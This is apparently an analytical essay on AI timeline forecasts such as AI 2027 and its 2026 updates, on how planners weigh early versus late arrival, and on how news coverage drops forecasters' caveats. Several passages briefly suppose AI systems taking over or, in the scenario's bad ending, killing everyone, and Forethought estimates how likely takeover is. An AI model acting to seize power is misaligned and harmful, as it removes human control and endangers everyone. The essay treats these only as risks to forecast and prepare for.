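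The EU considered a trigger for its high-risk AI duties but settled on fixed dates. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the Commission's proposal, under which the duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law removed the link to standards and made those dates the start dates. The proposed trigger depended on regulators' readiness rather than AI's abilities, but a capability trigger could also have a latest date, so that a dispute over whether a model had crossed the threshold could not delay a duty indefinitely.

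### Whether to give early arrival extra weight

The lead-time rule uses the same benefit *b* whenever the milestone arrives, but the same effort could achieve more in some futures than in others. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, uses *leverage* to mean a strategy's expected impact if the milestone arrives at a particular time. If leverage is much higher when AI arrives early, people should plan for early arrival more than its probability alone would suggest.

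Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on early arrival, partly because it is riskier and easier to plan for. In his comments on *Broad Timelines*, he added that relatively few people will have had time to work on the problem by then, and that he expects people to think more clearly about a concrete, near-term situation than about a distant one.

tlevin shows how much this can change a decision. Someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, that would make each later year of their work 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If they assume that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the choice is a tie, since seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect.

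Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions fall break the tie, narrowly in favor of the degree. He puts 15% of their importance before 2029 and 45% from 2029 to 2036. Studying gives up the 15 points and gains 40% of 45, which is 18. tlevin then counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 as a third as effective. After rescaling the total to 100, the years before 2029 have a weight of 44 and the years from 2029 to 2036 have 43. Studying now gives up 44 points to gain about 17, so the degree loses.

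The degree stops being worthwhile once the early multiplier exceeds 1.2, because 15 × 1.2 = 18. tlevin's figure of 3 is far above that, but he took it from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and he says it could be totally wrong. Someone who finds the argument for early leverage weak but not worthless could easily have a multiplier near 1.2, and shouldn't decide based on the multiplier alone.

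Forethought compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It accepts that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but points out that later arrival gives people more time to raise money, hire staff and understand the problem. The effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people who work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But this growth also makes each contribution less important, which is Greenblatt's point about neglectedness.

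Forethought's more original argument is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well, and that how well it would go depends on when AI arrives. To estimate this, its two authors each multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that they avoid serious mistakes in working out and combining what they want. For arrival in 2027, one author got 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or about 0.21. The same author got 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. A very fast takeoff lowered the 2027 figure by making it easier for a few people to seize control, and the growing power of authoritarian governments lowered the 2045 figure.

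The other author's figures were much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, which shows how little anyone knows about such probabilities. The authors' ratios were closer, with each valuing the future roughly 30% to 50% more if AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027. By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought warned that the authors could easily have ranked 2027 highest on another day.

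Its advice therefore depends on the reader's position. Experienced researchers and officials who can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival. Donors probably shouldn't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing an AI-assisted coup, should lean towards later dates. Their work matters only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if AI arrives later. It also lists projects that clearly need time, such as outreach to school pupils, support for politicians in junior offices, and building up AI safety research in China.

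Forethought left aside how likely each date is, which is where a shift in the forecast has the greatest effect. Suppose someone in early 2026 gave 2027 a 20% chance and a date around 2035 a 40% chance. To justify focusing on 2027, they would have to expect to reduce risk there by 2.6 to 3 times as much as in 2035. If they now give 2027 a 50% chance and 2035 a 25% chance, they need to expect only 0.65 to 0.75 times as much. A shift like this changes the best choice for many donors even though leverage stays the same.

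Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* thinks people who take early dates seriously often do the wrong work. The commenter argues that if AI arrives very soon, for example in 2027, researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time, which makes alignment research look worse and efforts to delay AI look better. The commenter had also seen almost no research on how to solve the other problems of advanced AI if it came early.

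### A plan for both outcomes

Mowshowitz says a plan must work if the crucial events come in 2027 and must have a fallback if they don't.

An AI safety organisation that relied on independent audits in Illinois would be unprepared if advanced AI arrived early, because the audits start in 2028. One that spent all its savings and exhausted its staff by the end of 2027 would be unprepared if it arrived late. An organisation could prepare for both by putting its best people on work that pays off within months, while keeping enough money to run until 2032 and a few junior staff on slower projects.

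The test would be too strict if applied to each measure separately. The inspectorate would be no use in 2027, but at a cost of 2 it is worth having anyway. The test makes more sense for a government's or organisation's measures as a whole, since some can cover the years in which others fail. The test also ignores probability. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of superintelligence in 2027 shouldn't spend half of their budget on it, and Mowshowitz's test has force only because he thinks the chance is much higher.

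He also admits that he knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. That leaves two ways to pass the first half of the test: try to improve the odds without making success likely, or try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence that soon.

### Forecasts that change their own dates

An AI forecast can affect when AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues, whose forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies aren't on track to align the AI they forecast, and that China could probably steal the method for training it and perhaps the model itself. If they convince enough people, that AI won't arrive by the date they forecast.

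Readers need to distinguish the overall chance of reaching the milestone from the chance with or without a slowdown. Suppose the chance of reaching it in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. A state deciding how soon to start its audits should use the 45%, because it has to be ready for either case. A national government deciding whether to order the slowdown should compare 60% with 10%, because its decision would make that difference. If its officials do nothing because they find 45% tolerable, they are relying on a figure that already includes the chance of a slowdown, which perhaps only they could order.

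An early forecast can also bring the date closer. Investors who believe that AGI is two years away will pay for more data centres, and a company that believes its rivals are nearly there has a reason to skip safety tests. When AI 2027 came out, Marcus accused it of helping the companies in this way. A forecaster who publishes an early date with a call for a pause is hoping that governments will react more strongly than investors do, and it is hard to say whether they will.

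The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published before the August 2026 update, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The year in the title is therefore the result of a policy the project wants, and the date to compare with *AI 2027* is 2030. The project hopes governments could gain the ten years from 2030 to 2040 by acting.

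The delay depends on a deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, with each able to verify the other's compliance. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries use the decade to solve alignment and spread AI's power more widely. The deal delays superintelligence but not all of AI's other effects, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work. A government that adopted the plan would gain ten years to work on alignment but would still need a policy on mass unemployment within about that time.

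One reader of the announcement doubted that American leaders would see AI development and competition with China as one problem by 2028, as the plan seemed to assume, because most politicians treat them as separate. The reader also thought that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal might take over the AI companies instead, which the scenario doesn't consider. Either objection could change how long the deal takes, and the November forecast leaves less time for it. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, leaders who come to support the deal during the 2028 election campaign will be too late.

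This is why Lifland and his co-authors want the pause first. Companies can stop training runs in days, whereas a treaty with inspections takes years. Suppose the treaty costs 5 and has a 30% chance of being ready in time, in which case it is worth 10. Its expected benefit is 3, so it isn't worth attempting on its own. If a pause raised that chance to 75%, the expected benefit would be 7.5, which is 2.5 more than the treaty's cost. The pause would then be worthwhile at any cost below 2.5, even if it had no other benefit, but only if the governments used the time to negotiate.

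## What readers take away from dates and caveats

An official choosing a start date for audits needs to know how likely the forecast date is and what it assumes. Most officials will learn of the forecast from a headline, a colleague's summary or a video rather than from the forecasters, and whoever wrote the summary or made the video had to decide which qualifications to leave out. AI 2027 and its updates have been summarized this way several times, so we can trace a caveat from the forecasters to their readers.

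### Where AI 2027 put its caveats

In April 2025, what readers learned about the date depended on how far they read.

| Place | What a reader could learn there about the date |
|---|---|
| Title | 2027, with no qualification |
| Opening lines | The story is the authors' "best guess" about superhuman AI, whose impact they expect "over the next decade" |
| Rest of the foreword | It is one of many possible futures, and predicting it is an "impossible task" |
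| A footnote | The story depicts "something like our mode", and the authors' medians are somewhat later |
| The timelines supplement | Full forecasts, with medians and ranges for each forecaster |
| Scott Alexander's launch post | A summary in flat dates, then the later medians and the advice to read the story as a fast scenario |

The foreword's caveats are general, so a reader can accept that Kokotajlo and colleagues had set themselves an impossible task and still assume that 2027 was the date they expected. Their medians were later, but they stated this only in the footnote, the supplement and the launch post.

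Alexander and Kokotajlo also dropped the caveat when they had to be brief. In his summary for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that AI would pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. In a New York Times interview that appeared in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". His median at the time was 2028, which only the words "or so" hinted at. People who watch video adaptations of the scenario can't click on footnotes, and these videos have had millions of views, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that made one of them.

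A paragraph added on 22 November 2025 moved the caveat to the front page, in brackets. It begins "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built", defines "modal" as most likely, and calls the medians "somewhat longer", with a link to a page about lopsided histograms. It doesn't give the medians as numbers, and "somewhat longer" covers both Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and Lifland's of 2031.

It is also slightly firmer than Lifland's later account. He told AXRP in August 2026 that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or "close to the modal year". Corrections also go out of date. After AI 2040 came out in 2026, the paragraph's link to the "latest forecasts" still led to the January numbers, which the April update had replaced.

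### The January 2026 coverage

The AI Futures Project published its new model at the end of December 2025, and newspapers reported within days that the apocalypse had been postponed. The project listed four of the headlines in its correction.

| Newspaper | Headline | What the authors had published |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" | Later dates for automated coding and superintelligence, and no date for human extinction |
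| The Independent | "AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns in 'doom timeline'" | Nothing of the kind; the words come from an Oxford researcher outside the project |
| Inc | "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline" | A story with superintelligence in 2027 and extinction in 2030, in one of its two endings |
| Daily Mirror | "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity" | A statement that they were highly uncertain and couldn't confidently predict a specific year |

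Fazl Barez, the researcher in the second headline, told The Independent in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that he doesn't agree with the project's timeline. He warned that AI could be humanity's last technology if nobody works out how to align it and make it safe, and he called the distance to that point "an open question". The headline left out his condition and made him sound as if he supported the timeline.

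The articles were more careful than their headlines. The Guardian's article, which ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, explained that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo's post saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. But it still measured the delay from 2027, so readers had to notice the quotation and recalculate the delay themselves.

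The AI Futures Project's main complaint was that the newspapers compared its old modal year with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. That output is neither a mode nor a median. Suppose a milestone requires two independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of happening within five years. A model with both inputs at their medians gives an answer of five years, but the chance that both happen by then is only 25%, so the real median is later.

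Several papers gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence and presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The date came from the project's website, which by default ran the model with Lifland's median inputs. Kokotajlo expected coding automation in late 2029 and a takeoff of about a year, which suggests superintelligence nearer to 2031. The 2034 date wasn't Lifland's forecast either, because his final median for AGI, a lesser milestone, was January 2035.

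Comparing medians with medians shows a less dramatic change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The Independent reported a delay of "about" three years, which is close to both. But it also said superintelligence had moved from late 2027 to 2034, from which readers could infer a delay of at least six years.

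The authors accepted some of the blame. They called the comparison "tricky" because they hadn't shown their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They published a year-by-year record of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. The new default probably did more good, since reporters had missed or ignored a note that had always been in the top left corner of the site, explaining that the dates were based on Lifland's inputs. The November paragraph had also been on the scenario's front page for six weeks without preventing the mistake.

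### What happened as others retold the story

Other outlets then rewrote the Guardian's article, some in other languages. In the story's bad ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* kept the words "most likely" but moved the extinction to the middle of the 2030s. TechCentral.ie made the same mistake in English by adding an "s" to "mid-2030", which makes the date about five years later.

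Two Croatian sites treated the caveat differently. The headline of tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* attributed to Kokotajlo a warning of the end of the world by 2027, but the article explained that 2027 was only the most likely date. Bug.hr's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* had a similar headline but no such explanation. The Independent dropped the caveat even without translation, leaving out of the short version of its own article that 2027 was the "most likely" year.

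In these few articles, the caveat sometimes appeared in the text but not in the headline, though the sample is too small to show how often articles keep caveats. eWeek's headline, *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), has another problem, because a forecaster who changes his mind doesn't give anyone more time. If the later date is right, people always had that time.

A mistake can still be repeated after it has been corrected. On 12 October 2026, nine months after the errors had been explained, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported on a small news site that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Neither year was his median. His most likely year was 2027, while 2034 came from Lifland's inputs and referred to superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own forecasts had been moving earlier since April. Anyone who relied on the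 article would have been badly surprised four weeks later.

### How the November 2026 update was worded and reported

The project's two earlier updates of 2026 had no predicted year in their titles, which were *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update: Uplift and Revenue* (August). In November, Lifland and colleagues put 2027 back in the title with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

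The title makes the forecast sound nearly certain, but the text is more careful. It opens with a warning that the authors wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors. The main forecast is qualified with "likely" and ends with a condition in brackets, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The authors are asking for such a slowdown, so they consider the outcome likely only if their advice isn't followed.

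"After all" causes a subtler problem. It suggests that the forecast has returned to where it started, which hides how much more confident the authors had become. In April 2025, 2027 was the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median was later. In November 2026, the authors thought the superhuman researcher more likely than not to arrive in 2027. A reader who takes the two titles together is comparing an old mode with a new median, the same mistake the project had corrected in newspapers in January.

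Leaving "60%" and "assuming" out of the title means accepting that many readers will get the year without its probability, which the authors had called a misunderstanding ten months earlier. They could reply that they believed the matter was urgent and that a title with those words would have reached fewer people, which may be true.

Kokotajlo himself dropped the first caveat before any journalist could. In a remark that Mother Jones quoted, he said it seemed that the explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", without mentioning that a slowdown could change this. The omission matters because readers who aren't told that government action could make a difference may see nothing to ask their government for.

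Mother Jones otherwise handled the uncertainty well. It told readers that even people worried about these risks mostly expect the worst of them in a few years rather than a few months. It also reported new OpenAI research which found that the company's models were improving only slightly faster than before, on a measure similar to METR's. The forecast alone would have given readers a much less mixed picture.

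*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published in Defense One, a news site about the American military, carried a headline that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". With "may" and "as soon as", the claim would be equally true if the chance were 3% or 60%, which makes it hard to fault but nearly useless to a planner. The headline also concerns superintelligence, while the AI Futures team's "likely" applied to a superhuman researcher, which comes earlier.

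Well-informed people mix up milestones too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil by reporting their chances of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo's was "higher than 50%" and Erdil's was about 20%. A few paragraphs later, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". That doesn't follow from the first estimate, since it requires more capable AI a year earlier. Kokotajlo may well believe both, but a reader who saw only the second statement would not know that the published chance of even expert-level AI by then was as low as 35%.

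Mowshowitz headed part of his review of the November forecasts "Time Until What?" Over those weeks, the AI Futures team forecast a superhuman researcher in 2027, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. All three could be right because they are about different events. Someone who reads them in the same week will probably remember only that people in AI have become more frightened and that the predicted year is 2027.

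### What experiments show about stated uncertainty

Stating the uncertainty in a figure only slightly reduced people's trust in the figure and its source in five experiments on 5,780 people, though writers often leave uncertainty out for fear of losing that trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports the experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a single figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others saw the figure with a remark that the true number might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, and their trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words.

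Those were estimates of present facts, and a forecast of AGI is much less certain. A closer comparison is *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), in which Lauren Howe and colleagues showed 1,174 Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Adding both a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists. The gain disappeared if the scientists also said that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

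In the November 2025 paragraph, the authors said they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, which is true, but gave the numbers only through a link. If Howe's result carries over to AI, a range in the text would probably have helped their credibility more, though adding "we don't know" to the range might have cancelled the benefit.

Journalists don't seem to gain trust by cutting caveats. In *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research* (2008), Jakob Jensen gave 601 people news stories about cancer studies. Readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when a story reported the study's limitations and attributed them to the scientists who had done it.

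Words such as "likely" are a separate difficulty because people read different odds into them. One reader of the AI Futures Project's correction suggested that the project use its probability words more consistently, and pointed it to "words of estimative probability", a phrase from a 1964 essay by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent. In 1951 Kent's office had reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

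Official definitions haven't removed the problem. American intelligence agencies now use "likely" for 55% to 80%, and the UN's climate panel uses it for anything above 66%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's vocabulary on more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Most people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Putting the numbers beside the words in the same sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning. This suggests that the "likely" in the November forecast needed a percentage next to it.

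Readers can also misread ranges. In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory found that people disagree about how likely the different values in a numerical range are. Some think every value is equally likely, while others imagine a bell curve centered on the best estimate, especially if the writer gives one. AI forecasts have neither shape, because their probability is concentrated in the early years and then declines slowly over decades.

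Readers can also focus on a central estimate and overlook the range around it. Hurricane forecasters draw a cone that covers the storm's probable path, often with a line down the middle. In August 2004, Hurricane Charley turned and struck south of Tampa Bay, still inside the cone. Kenneth Broad and colleagues (2007) reported in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* that many residents had watched the line and thought they were safe.

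Headlines may have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave people factual articles that contained two trends, such as a small recent rise in burglaries and a larger fall over ten years. Readers remembered the trend in the headline better than the other one. They may likewise remember a year in the title better than a median date in the eighth paragraph.

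None of these experiments was about AI, and the evidence on AI dates is thin. The most relevant study is *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed about 2,400 Americans. Some read that AI could displace workers such as software engineers, teachers and nurses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. The forecasts made people slightly more anxious but hardly changed their views on when jobs would disappear, or their support for policies such as retraining and a basic income.

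A larger project by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), had 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them care less about present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi varied only the kind of risk and did not test the effect of dates.

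Neither study tested what happens when a forecaster names a year and then changes it, or whether it helps to explain that the year was a mode. The claim that AI 2027's title will damage its authors' credibility is therefore still a guess, as is the hope that an early date will move the public to act. Menon and Zhang's result slightly weakens that hope, though a survey respondent who reads one paragraph isn't much like a politician who has read the whole scenario. According to the Irish Examiner, Vice-President JD Vance seemed to refer to AI 2027 in an interview soon after it came out, and how he understood the caveats may matter more than the average response in any survey.

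### One forecast written four ways

In the invented forecast used earlier to distinguish the mode from the median, a milestone had a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of August 2029. Here the milestone is AGI, and it also has a 90% chance of arriving by 2045. These probabilities assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. With a slowdown, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would be 10%. Each sentence below is a fair report of part of this forecast.

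| Form | Sentence | What it tells a reader | What it invites them to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | "AGI is most likely to arrive in 2027." | Which single year to watch most closely | The 80% chance that the year is wrong |
| A median with a range | "AGI has an even chance of arriving by August 2029, and the 80% range is 2027 to 2045." | How uncertain the forecaster is | That 2027 is likelier than any other year |
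| A probability by a deadline | "There is a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027." | Whether a plan with that deadline is safe | What happens after the deadline |
| A conditional statement | "The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 25% if nobody slows AI down and 10% if governments do." | What a decision could change | How likely a slowdown is |

The year is the easiest part of a forecast to remember and to get wrong. Editors can turn "most likely to arrive in 2027" into "will arrive in 2027" without noticing the change in meaning. If the forecaster gave 2027 only a 20% chance, they then have an 80% chance of looking foolish.

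How readers interpret the median and range depends largely on their habits. Someone who looks for a single number will take away August 2029, as the people in Florida took the line on the map. Someone else will see an 18-year range and decide that the forecaster has no idea.

The probability that AGI will arrive by a given date suits officials best, because their plans have deadlines. But the writer chooses the date. The same forecast gives 25% by the end of 2027 and 54% by the end of 2029, so a writer can calm readers by quoting only the first figure or alarm them by quoting only the second. Giving both takes only a few more words. Readers may also round 25% down to "no", and then feel misled if AGI arrives by then.

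Only the conditional statement, of the four, shows a government how much its decision matters. It doesn't give the overall chance, which an ordinary planner needs. It is also the longest, so it is the most likely to lose its second half, as happened in November.

Forecasters can't control how others shorten their work, but they can put the probability in the title. A blog post could be called "A 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, unless governments slow it down". An editor could still cut that to "AGI by 2027", but would have to delete the number, which is harder to miss than the bracketed paragraph that editors overlooked in January 2026.
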